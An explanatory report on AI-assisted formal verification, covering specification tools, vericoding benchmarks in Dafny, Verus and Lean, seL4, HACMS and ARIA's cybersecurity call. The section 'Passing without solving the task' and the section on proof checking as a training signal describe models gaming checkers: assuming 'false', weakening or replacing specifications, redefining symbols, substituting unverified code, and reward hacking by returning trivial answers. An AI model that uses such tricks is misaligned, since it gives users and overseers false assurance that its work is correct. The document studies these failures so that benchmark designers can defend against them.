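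Fifteen professional developers tried TiCoder in a controlled study on benchmark problems. Their judgments of whether AI-written code was correct were accurate 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also reported a lower mental load when using it. The study was small, and the developers read examples rather than logical formulas, so it doesn't show that people can spot an error in a formula. TiCoder also can't find an ambiguity if all its candidate programs share the same misreading.

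Some evidence supports the stronger kinds of specification as well. On Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects, assertions written by language models caught one fault in eight, including some that an established tool for deriving assertions had missed. Another system, 3DGen, translated the prose of internet standards into a specialised language and produced verified programs for reading 20 network formats. Lahiri, who helped develop much of this work, acknowledges that most of it concerns benchmarks of self-contained functions. Programmers spend much of their time changing existing systems, where a request such as "add caching" also implies that everything else should stay as it was. Specifying this implied requirement is still an open problem.

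### Tools for writing and auditing specifications

*The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, by the non-profit Atlas Computing, proposes a complete chain of four kinds of tools. For the sorting program, a generator would turn "sort these payments" into candidate specifications. A review tool would show how the candidates differ, perhaps by showing that one allows 3, 1, 3 to become 1, 3. A synthesiser would then write a program from the chosen specification, and a prover would supply evidence that the program meets it. If a software library used by the program changed later, the same specification could be used to generate a new version of the program.

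The abstract of a talk, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024), describes the organisation's work with the Topos Institute on a roadmap for these tools. Miyazono (2025), in *Atlas Computing updates*, announced a grant to prototype the generation and review of specifications, starting with descriptions of cryptography. Cryptography was a sensible place to start because its standards are precise and often come with known correct answers. The update gives no measurements of the tool. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* describes a similar project to help test AI systems that write code. In February 2026, Miyazono described a new strategy of building organisations to work on neglected problems in AI resilience, including biosecurity and the security of model weights, so specifications may no longer be the main focus.

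The interaction strand of ARIA's programme is broader, covering physical systems as well as code. Ammann wants tools that help people state requirements when the relevant knowledge is unspoken or spread across several people, and auditing tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions. ARIA's February 2025 call includes showing users sample runs of a system alongside the guarantees proved about it. In the epidemic example, officials might see a simulated outbreak that keeps 49 beds full for two months. This meets the 50-bed limit, but the hospital might not have enough staff to sustain it. The officials could then add a limit on how long demand stays high.

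Miyazono's talk *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications* raises the related possibility of grouping the states a program can reach and labelling each group. Without reading the formulas, an auditor could then notice a group that shouldn't exist.

ARIA has selected teams for the interaction strand but doesn't name them on its project page. It said in its call that it would judge their work mainly by reviews from other teams on the programme. These reviews can show whether an interface is pleasant and useful, but people may also like an interface that gives them false confidence. A better test would be to plant errors in specifications and count how many users find with and without the tool. The TiCoder study did something close to this for programs. Outside ARIA, a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, *Specification Engineering*, asked how people can debug, validate and repair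 specifications.

### Whose risk limit

A specification can faithfully record the wrong person's wishes. In the epidemic example, somebody chose to accept a 1% chance of running out of hospital beds. Patients, hospital managers and shop owners might each have chosen a different number, and a proof can't determine which number is right.

ARIA offered £3.4m for research on this and related questions. In the October 2024 call, Dalrymple asks for ways to let representative groups deliberate about acceptable risks, and for bargaining methods for when people can't agree. Dalrymple also mentions societal risk curves, which regulators use for nuclear power and aviation. These curves permit deadlier accidents less often. A curve might allow one accident in 10,000 years that kills ten or more people, but only one in a million years that kills a hundred or more.

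ARIA funded six teams. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, aims to combine people's views on risk thresholds and safety conditions. It draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

Combining thresholds is the easier part. The median is harder to manipulate than the average, although it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose five people prefer limits of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The average is about 2.7%, but the last person could raise it to 6.7% by claiming to prefer 30%. The median is 1%, and that person can't raise it by naming a higher number.

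Whole specifications are more difficult. Suppose a town can achieve any two of three aims but not all three: keeping demand below 50 beds, keeping schools open, and keeping vaccination voluntary. Three residents each want a different pair. If they vote on each aim separately, every aim wins by two votes to one, so the resulting specification is impossible to meet. Formal tools can detect the contradiction before anyone acts on it, but the residents still have to decide which aim to give up. Another of the six teams, led by Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on deliberation, which might help because people sometimes change their minds after hearing from others.

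ARIA planned a further £1m for a later phase that would evaluate the effects on society. Even a fair procedure includes only the people its organisers invite, though others may be affected, for example if an infection spreads to the next town.

### Specifications without proofs

A specification can be useful before anyone proves anything about the program. With the repaired sorting specification, a tester can generate 10,000 random lists, run the program on each and check the outputs automatically, without working out the correct answers in advance. Most of the assertions that caught Java faults in Defects4J were useful in the same way.

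The program can also check every output while in service and withhold any that fails. Each list it releases is then correct, provided the checking code works. For the user of that list, this is as good as a proof about the sorting program, although a faulty program might often return nothing. Some requirements can't be checked from a single output. For example, whether a program leaks information about a password depends on how its outputs would differ for other passwords. For a physical system, a check may also come too late, for instance after a valve has opened.

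These less demanding uses could bring specifications to engineers who would never write a proof. Galois, a formal-methods company, criticises earlier tools as made by and for proof experts, without research into how ordinary engineers might use them. Its VERSE project lets developers write specifications next to their code and check them with lightweight tests as well as automated proofs. In *A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development*, posted on the forum of the modelling language Alloy, an engineer reports that specification and verification became the bottleneck once several teams adopted coding agents. The teams responded by automating lightweight formal methods and writing down first what must always remain true. This is one engineer's experience, with no comparison group, but it fits the argument that errors and effort move to the specification.

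A formal specification also helps reviewers notice ambiguity. They can easily overlook the two readings of "remove duplicates" in a request, but writing a formula requires choosing one, which makes the difference hard to miss. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers can read the formula.

### Harms that resist formal statement

Some harms have no agreed measure. People disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation, or whether a remark is a joke or a humiliation. If engineers base the specification on a measurable proxy for such a harm, an AI system can meet the specification and still cause the harm. For example, a system forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them.

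Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a harm by forbidding something broader. For example, instead of defining misuse of medical records, they can prove that a program never sends data outside the hospital, though this also blocks legitimate sharing. The approach works well when the program can do its job without the forbidden behaviour. It doesn't suit a chatbot that might manipulate people, because the equivalent rule would ban it from talking to them.

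Another option is to use a neural network to represent the human concept, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places at level 4 on its scale for specifications. A proof can then show that the network would classify a system's behaviour as acceptable. But if the network learned the concept imperfectly, a search for behaviour that passes may find the cases the network misclassifies.

Comparing an action with doing nothing, as Ammann proposes, removes the need to say how much harm is acceptable in absolute terms. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why the comparison needs care. In its example, half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 20% die. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both reduce the death rate from 50% to 20%, so a limit on added risk would treat them as equal. But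 the second drug, unlike the first, kills people who would have survived without treatment (10% of all patients).

Richens and colleagues propose a formal definition of harm that distinguishes the two drugs. This is encouraging, since it shows that an objection to one definition can lead to a better one. But the new definition depends on what would have happened to each patient without treatment. Nobody can observe that, so the difficulty shifts from writing the specification to building a world model with more causal detail.

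The most convincing reply is to choose areas where people already state harm in numbers. Grid operators have voltage limits, and drug manufacturers have storage temperature limits. This answers the objection for those systems, but the objection largely stands for general-purpose AI, whose users can ask for almost anything.

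## AI systems that write programs together with their proofs

Once engineers have a specification, someone still has to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. The proof has usually taken more effort than the program. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and that large ones took experts years. AI models can now attempt both jobs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes a program from an informal request without any proof.

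### From a specification to an accepted program

Suppose an engineer wants a program that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification requires the result to appear in the list, and no number in the list to be larger. A run might go as follows:

1. A harness, the software that connects the model to the checker, sends the model the specification with blanks for the program and the proof.
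2. The model proposes a program that starts with 0 as the largest number so far, goes through the list, and switches to any larger number it meets.
3. The checker rejects this, with an error message that it can't prove that the result appears in the list. The program is indeed wrong, since it returns 0 for the list −4, −2.
4. The harness returns the message to the model, which changes the program to start from the first number in the list.
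5. The checker rejects the new version too, although it is correct. The checker can't work out by itself what is true halfway through the loop.
6. The model adds a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here it says that the current value appears in the list and that no number examined so far is larger.
7. The checker confirms that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specification once the program has examined the whole list. The harness accepts the program.

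Models fail most often at step 5. VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems for the Rust verifier Verus, tests coding and proof writing separately. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems. When given the specification and correct code, it completed the proof for 14%. It had one attempt at each task and received no error messages.

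### Automatic solvers and explicit proofs

How much of the proof the model has to write depends on the language. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, an automatic solver looks for the proof, and the model supplies only what the solver can't find, such as loop invariants. Verus works the same way for Rust, which companies use for production software. Verification is harder in Verus because Rust's ordinary integers, unlike Dafny's, have an upper limit, so the model must also prove that no addition exceeds it.

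In Lean, the model usually writes the proof itself, as a series of commands called tactics. For the largest-number program, it might prove the claim for a list with one number and then show that adding a number keeps it true. At each step, the model may need the exact name of a theorem from Lean's library. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the difference as a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus and a "search barrier" in Lean.

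Lean takes more work, but its small kernel checks the complete proof, whereas users of Dafny and Verus normally have to trust a large solver. So although scores in Lean are lower, each success is a somewhat stronger result.

*WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic solving for routine steps with explicit Lean proofs for the rest. With a small computing budget, the combination raised the success rate on one set of problems from 15% to 55%.

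### The 2025 starting point

Bursuc and colleagues, most of them at the Beneficial AI Foundation or MIT, assembled 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They took problems from earlier verification benchmarks, collections of programming exercises, and the documentation of mathematical software. Where a source had a program and a proof, they replaced both with blanks. Where it had only an English description, a language model wrote the specification. Models also translated specifications between the three languages, and another model compared each translation with its source. After the team removed files that didn't compile or had other faults, 10,868 tasks remained.

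Nine general-purpose models then attempted the tasks without special training. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten per task in a difficult set about arithmetic with very large numbers, and received the checker's errors after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | About 2,300 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
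| Verus | About 2,200 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | About 2,400 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, including in ARIA's cybersecurity call of May 2026. An engineer would have had to run all nine models to get those figures.

The table leaves out about 4,000 Lean tasks from FVAPPS, an earlier benchmark for which an AI model wrote the specifications from programming exercises. Bursuc and colleagues reported these tasks separately because the specifications are weaker and permit more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of them, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks.

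Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Adding an English description to the specification made no significant difference on the one set of problems where the team tried it.

The gap between the languages is hard to interpret, because the mix of tasks differed and some translations were poor. *AlgoVeri* therefore gives models the same 77 classical algorithms, with identical requirements, in all three languages. Even in Dafny, the most automated of the three, Gemini 3 Flash scored only 40.3%. Bursuc and colleagues suggested that scores in Lean were low because models had learned it mainly from mathematics, and because the harness let them see how their proof was going only five times, while a person writing Lean sees it continuously.

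### Scores in 2026

A rerun strongly supports the second reason. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks. With the original harness it solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the figure of about 22% for GPT-5 on the same tasks in 2025. The new harness let the model reason before answering, kept earlier attempts in view, and provided a search tool for Lean's library. With this harness, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks using ten model calls per task and 95.0% using 50.

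The 2025 score in Lean reflected the test procedure as much as the models. Weaker models gained less from the extra calls. GPT-5.4-mini reached 57%, and it solved 18% of the 62 tasks about very large numbers, compared with 87% for GPT-5.4.

The ten-call run cost about $65 for all 423 tasks, or 15 cents each, assuming the provider charged nothing for rereading earlier text. That is far less than a proof engineer would cost. But the 95% applies to only three of the eight groups of Lean tasks behind the 27% figure. It leaves out the lowest-scoring group, 603 tasks based on the NumPy library that use a newer Lean feature. All nine models together had solved 7.6% of those. The rerun also didn't cover Dafny or Verus.

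Other work on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems, shows a similar rise. OpenAI's o3 found 4.9% of the proofs in a single trial (Ye et al., *VERINA*, 2026). GPT-5 produced verified programs for 64.6% of the problems in WybeCoder, which used 16 agents per problem with up to 32 turns each. The system in *P³* (2026) plans the program and its proof together, so that it can choose a program that is easy to prove correct. Gemini 3 Pro solved 72.0% this way, compared with 59.3% with ordinary Lean tools alone. These systems had different budgets and slightly different tasks, so the scores are not a ranking of the models, but they show that single-attempt results such as VeriContest's 14% are a poor guide to what a model can do over many attempts.

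### When the model also writes the specification

CLEVER is a harder test, with 161 Lean problems that each start from an English description. The model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem.

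Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the CLEVER problems to agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result was 59 of 161, but this may understate the models' ability because of errors in the references. The agents often reported such errors, and Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 references contained them. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings one by one and accepted all of them. In 13 further cases, the English had two defensible readings, and the model's reading differed from the reference's.

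A correct specification can't be equivalent to a wrong one, so about half the benchmark penalised correct answers. The agents completed up to 96.2% of the problems without such faults. That result is less certain than the figure of 59, because it relies partly on the agents' own judgment of whether a specification was valid, and the researchers systematically inspected only the strongest system's work. Even so, the benchmark had clearly become too easy for the models.

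CLEVER uses short textbook exercises. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) notes, in a comparison with its own system, that GPT-5.5 succeeded at the end-to-end task on only 5.5% of 687 contest problems from VeriContest.

### Passing without solving the task

All these scores count programs that a checker accepted. A model can get a program accepted without doing what the task's author wanted, and benchmark designers have found many different ways this can happen.

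| How a program passes | Example | Typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is too weak | The result only has to be at least 0, so the program returns 0 | Hidden tests; removing weak tasks |
| The specification contains the answer | It defines a function that computes the result, and the program calls it | Making such functions unavailable to the running program |
| The proof assumes what it needs | The model adds the assumption "false", from which everything follows | Rejecting new assumptions |
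| The model changes the specification | It replaces the requirement with "true" | Copying only the model's own parts into a clean file |
| The model redefines a symbol | It redefines "less than or equal to" so that every comparison is true | Rules and an AI judge that inspect new definitions |

The last three are clearly cheating, and harnesses can block most of them automatically. Weak specifications are different because the program does meet them. Bursuc and colleagues examined a small random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So perhaps a quarter of the passes solved a different task from the one the source described.

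Sometimes the program has hardly any specification. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published system that writes a program in Dafny and then converts it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's programs for a standard set of exercises, but 94.7% of those accepted had no statement of what the result should be. The system's designers had never asked for such a statement. For these programs, "verified" meant only that Dafny had checked basic matters, such as whether the program always finishes.

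Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each proof to be linked to a separate specification written by another AI agent. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% failed on another. If the tests and the conversion to Rust were correct, these programs met specifications that didn't capture the task.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of larger programs, has some of the most thorough screening. The paper describes a submission for finding shortest paths in a network. The model defined the function as whatever answer satisfies the specification, which made the proof trivial. It then attached a conventional algorithm, which the proof did not cover, for the computer to run instead. The program's answers matched those of the reference program on 20,440 test networks, so tests would not have revealed the trick. Ye and colleagues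 now ban the Lean feature that allows this substitution.

Their grader also rejected 368 proofs for relying on assumptions outside Lean's three standard axioms. Many used a command that runs a calculation in Lean's compiler and accepts the result without a check by the kernel. The claims could well be true, but anyone who accepts them has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

Even a correct program with a valid proof may be too slow to be useful, because most specifications don't cover running time. The tests in P³ revealed programs whose running time grows exponentially. If such a program needs 2ⁿ steps for a list of n items, a list of 50 would take about 13 days at a billion steps per second.

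### From single functions to repositories

Real software consists of many functions that depend on each other, and changing one can break proofs elsewhere. Vero tests AI agents on this kind of software with 43 repositories (complete sets of project files), which Ye and colleagues translated into Lean from existing projects, including cryptographic libraries and smart contracts. The repositories contain a total of 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The original code averages about 2,900 lines per repository. Agents had 90 minutes for each repository, which counted as solved only if they proved every specification.

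| Model | Repositories solved, of 43 | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 27 | $2,865 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | $1,983 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | $928 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | $633 |

The best agent therefore cost about $67 per repository, or $106 for each one it finished. It wrote a median of 1,077 lines of proof for 65 lines of code, well above the usual ratio for human experts. Some of the weaker agents were still writing when time ran out, so a longer limit would probably have helped them.

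GPT-5.5 at its highest effort proved 87% of the individual specifications. Its failures tended to cluster. In one repository, a smart contract that works like a piggy bank, every agent proved the same 17 specifications, which concern a single operation, such as that only the owner can break the bank open. They all failed the same six, which concern every state the contract could ever reach, such as that the balance in its records always matches the money it holds. To prove this, an agent has to find a property that is true at the start and that every operation preserves, like a loop invariant for a whole system.

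Agents sometimes proved more specifications when they could choose the program. In five cases, they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved all 250 specifications. They proved 201 when they had to use the original algorithm.

Before the agents started, people spent between several hours and a few days per repository choosing the code, reviewing its translation and checking the specifications, plus about $60 of model use. This took much longer than the agents' 90 minutes. Vero also accepts a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that the reference program is wrong, and the agents' proofs of this kind exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't expose a specification that is too weak, since many programs meet it.

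Agents do better when a project already exists and they only need to fill gaps in its proofs. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports results on only 100 of the 500 such tasks in VeriSoftBench, a benchmark drawn from real Lean projects. Recent agents solved 93 to 100 of these without specialised tools. One setup with Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 by the benchmark's rules, but only 89 under a stricter rule about axioms. The harness mattered here too, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks with one and at most 70 with another.

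None of these projects is close to the size of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose verification took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's cybersecurity call. Those 9,300 lines are more than 140 times the median length of the code GPT-5.5 wrote in Vero. Tan's trial on a real cryptographic library also gave weak results. It is reasonable to expect AI to substantially reduce the work needed for projects like seL4, but the experiments so far don't show by how much.

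### Proof checking as a training signal

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. For programming, the reward usually comes from tests, and models learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. If three tests determine the reward, for example, a program can pass by storing the three answers.

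Dalrymple argued in his November 2025 interview with ARIA that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to hack, because a proof has to cover every case. A program that only stores three answers cannot be proved to meet a specification about all possible lists. He hoped AI companies would train models on the programme's open-source tools, with tasks such as verifying a firewall, which would make the models better at using the tools and the tools more valuable.

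AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek-Prover both learned from Lean's checks of their proofs, and neither could change the theorem it had to prove. AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Programs are more vulnerable because the model chooses what to prove things about. Tan tested this by training a small open model with 7 billion parameters on 618 Dafny problems from the vericoding benchmark. A program earned 1 point if Dafny accepted it and 0.1 if it only compiled. Attempts to alter the specification earned nothing. On 265 problems that the model hadn't trained on, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

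Some of this apparently large improvement came from shortcuts. Tan read some of the programs and found that they had become short and repetitive. One problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a function that calculated the area, so the model called that function. Tan inspected only five problems, so the share of the improvement that came from such shortcuts is unknown.

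Dafny had worked correctly. Tan then had a stronger model rate each of the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the English and leaked answers, and kept 1,149. Training on these was much harder, and the average reward on unseen problems peaked at 0.247 before falling to 0.097. In a later version, the model could see the errors Dafny reported and try up to four times, and training raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain was smaller than the first experiment's, but it is more likely to reflect real skill.

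A few bad specifications can seriously distort training, especially early on. Suppose a program that returns 0 satisfies the specifications of 10 tasks in 100, and the model can solve two of the other 90. Once it discovers this shortcut, 10 of its 12 rewards come from returning 0.

Dalrymple's argument therefore holds only if the specification captures the whole task. A proof against a weak specification can be less informative than a test. A single test with the correct number of cowbells would have caught the program that returned 0, even though the proof covered every input. Using proofs and tests together catches more errors than using either alone, and it is practical, since hidden tests caught errors in Vempaty and colleagues' verified programs.

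Some tasks have an exact definition, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small model to do this and to give evidence that its answer was right. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the evidence is that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84, so any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6. A simple checker can confirm this, and no wrong answer can pass, however the model was trained. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since the model proves individual answers correct and may fail to produce a valid proof for some inputs.

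Few programs have a definition that exact. For the rest, developers could at least try trivial programs on each specification, such as ones that return 0, an empty list or the input unchanged, before using it as a reward. If Dafny or Lean accepts one of these for a task that a trivial program can't do, the specification isn't ready to train on.

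## Verified software for critical infrastructure

Most of the programs that AI agents have verified in benchmarks are small, and nobody depends on them. Software that protects a power station or a hospital network is larger, has to run fast, and keeps changing for years after its release. Engineers verified a few programs of this kind before AI models could help, and they kept good records of how much effort the verification took and how well the software kept attackers out.

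### What seL4 and CompCert cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. An error in it can expose everything else on the machine. A research team in Australia proved in Isabelle that seL4's C code never does anything its specification forbids. The team first proved that a detailed prototype follows the specification, then that the C code follows the prototype.

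ARIA's cybersecurity call cites about 27 person-years for seL4's 9,300 lines of code. The seL4 team's own summary, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, lists 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, which matches that total. But the main proof, finished in 2009, left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. It covered only 7,500 lines, so about a fifth of the 9,300 was unverified at that point.

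The effort depends on what one counts. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give this breakdown:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and code | 2.2 |
| Specifications and proofs of correctness | 11.5 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9.0 |
| Proof for a faster way of passing messages | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2.0 |
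| Link to a language for describing system configurations | 2.0 |
| Total | 31.2 |

ARIA doesn't say which of these it includes. The first five rows add up to 27.2, and leaving out the first and last rows gives 27.0. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) counts only 13 person-years because it leaves out the tools and later proofs, while Trustworthy Systems counts about 25 for the work up to 2009.

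For anyone planning a new project, the most useful figure is none of these. Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar kernel would take eight person-years by the same method, including two to write it, because the tools now exist. AI assistance therefore has to beat eight person-years, not 27, to be an improvement. The team puts its own cost at $362 per line of code and the cost of a repeat at $127. An industry rule of thumb for a demanding conventional security certification, which provides less assurance, is $1,000 per line. (The team's 2009 paper gave $10,000 by mistake.)

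Tests and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification properly began, and the verification found another 144. Many were typos, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Later proofs took much less work than the first. The C code was already known to follow the short specification, so the team could reason about the specification instead of the code to show that a program can't alter memory it has no permission to change. This took about seven person-months, and the team estimates that a direct proof about the code would have taken roughly ten times as long.

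CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. The proof takes most of the compiler out of the trusted computing base. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes the verified part as 14 passes, each of which translates or improves the program a little. The whole chain preserves the program's behaviour if every pass does, so each pass can be proved correct separately.

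Published figures for CompCert differ too. Fisher and colleagues give 42,000 lines of code and proof and three person-years of work; Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years; and ARIA gives roughly 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years. These figures probably describe successive versions of the compiler as it grew. Even six person-years is about half the effort that went into seL4's specifications and correctness proofs.

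Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One sentence is almost enough to specify a compiler's correct behaviour, while a microkernel's takes a long document. The parts of a microkernel also depend on each other so closely that engineers can't prove them correct one by one. If this is right, lines of code are a poor guide to how hard a component will be to verify. A short specification and separable parts probably matter more, with or without AI.

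### HACMS: attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

A proof that code meets its specification doesn't by itself show that attackers will fail. DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether they would by paying professional attackers to try to break into vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software. The aircraft included a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

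The attackers had no physical access, but they could read all the documents and source code. In the first six weeks, they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a language designed to rule out common memory errors. They did not prove that all of the roughly 80,000 lines did exactly what they should. They proved three properties of the system as a whole:

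- The software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motors.

In the next phase, the team added a second computer to the quadcopter and ran seL4 on it. seL4 isolated the flight-critical software from an unverified Linux system that ran a camera application. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly. This arrangement was closer to that of real products, in which engineers can rarely replace all the old software.

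| Vehicle | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Attack by radio for six weeks | They took control in flight |
| Quadcopter after the first phase | The same | They found no way in |
| Quadcopter and helicopter after the second phase | The same | They found no way in |
| The same two vehicles | Run any code on the Linux system, with full administrator rights | They could not get out of it or disrupt the vehicle |
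| Helicopter after the third phase | Use malware loaded by a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera | They could not make it leave its permitted area |

In one test, the attackers destroyed the camera application from inside the Linux system during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

The comparison between the first two rows is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems. The original quadcopter had no security, so requiring a password might have been enough to stop the attack that worked. To isolate the effect of the proofs, DARPA would have needed a second quadcopter with the same new design but no proofs. The fourth row is much stronger evidence, because the attackers started with control of one part of the computer, and the only barrier between them and the flight software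 was the separation that the seL4 team had proved.

The account also comes from the programme's organisers, and the attackers did not have the AI tools available now. Still, six weeks of attacks with access to the source code is a harder test than most commercial products face before release.

### ARIA's £20m call

Under Fisher, who led HACMS, ARIA has adopted the same basic plan for its May 2026 cybersecurity call. Some teams build verified software, and a separate team attacks it. ARIA says it is acting now because AI has made attacks cheaper. Its examples include Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

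ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams, with about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one attacking team, with £2m to £3m. Work was to start on 1 September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, the building teams would spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers would spend one week trying to break it, and everyone would spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attackers would be able to watch the work and prepare during the first six weeks.

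This is much faster than earlier projects. ARIA expects building teams of two to four people, or at most five person-years over 15 months. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second seL4 would take eight person-years, and ARIA wants several components from each team. Teams are supposed to make up the difference by using AI heavily, with up to £200,000 of computing per cycle on average. Over seven cycles that would be £1.4m, roughly half of a typical grant.

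The short cycles let ARIA raise its targets as AI models improve. But the attackers have one week instead of six, and they have to divide it among three to five systems. Even if AI lets them do more in that time, each attack is a weaker test than the one the HACMS quadcopter passed.

ARIA judges proposals on the importance of the target, the precision of the claim, how much the team's method depends on AI, how the team handles risks, its ability and motivation, and the benefit to the UK. It excludes projects with vague claims, projects that only build tools, and projects with no plausible route to real use. Its six examples show the kind of claim it wants. The first is a control plane for private networks, described below, and the others are in this table:

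| Component | What the proof would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Server for SSH, the standard way to log in to remote machines | Malformed messages can't corrupt memory, and nobody gets a session without valid authentication | The cryptographic functions and the operating system |
| Server for TLS, which encrypts web traffic | It follows the standard and can't be tricked into weaker encryption than both sides support | The same, as well as hardware and information leaked through timing |
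| Output path for an AI system | Every output passes through the required checks, in order | Whether the checks themselves are any good |
| Kernel of a proof assistant | It accepts only statements that follow from the axioms | The software that finds the proofs |
| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools and files it has permission for | Whether it uses them well |

The teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that anyone can inspect their claims. Secrecy may be difficult anyway, because a proof about a program usually reveals a lot about how the program works. The teams keep ownership of the software, but if they have taken no steps towards selling or deploying it within a year of the project's end, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require an open licence.

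ARIA planned to tell the first applicants its decisions by 31 July, so the first cycle would have ended in late October. As of 12 November 2026, however, ARIA's funding page listed no teams or results. ARIA said only that it would announce the successful applicants "in the coming months". It was also reviewing a second batch of proposals, received by 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA expects to fund few projects from the second and later batches, and may fund none from a given batch.

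### One target in detail: who may connect to whom

WireGuard is a widely used protocol for encrypted connections between devices. Each device has a secret key and a matching public key, and accepts connections only from devices whose public keys are in its configuration. The hard part for a large organisation is keeping thousands of configurations correct as staff leave, laptops go missing and access rules change, which is done by software called a control plane. ARIA points out that researchers have verified important parts of WireGuard itself, but that the control planes in wide use, such as Tailscale's, are unverified.

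A water company might have an engineer's laptop, a pump controller and a billing server. Under company policy, the laptop and the pump controller may connect to each other, but the billing server may not connect to either.

In the threat model, the attacker can read and alter messages between the control plane and the devices, and can try to enrol their own device. They may also have taken over one legitimate device, such as the billing server, and want to use it to reach the pumps, or have stolen the laptop and hope it still works after the company has cancelled its access.

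Let C(x) be the set of devices whose keys are in device x's configuration. The invariant is that if y is in C(x), the company has approved both x and y, and its policy allows them to connect. In the example, the billing server must never be in C(pump controller).

A specification that only rules out forbidden connections is too weak, because a control plane that gives every device an empty configuration satisfies it. The specification must also require that approved devices get the connections the policy allows. ARIA's outline includes this requirement because it specifies "exactly" the configuration that the policy requires.

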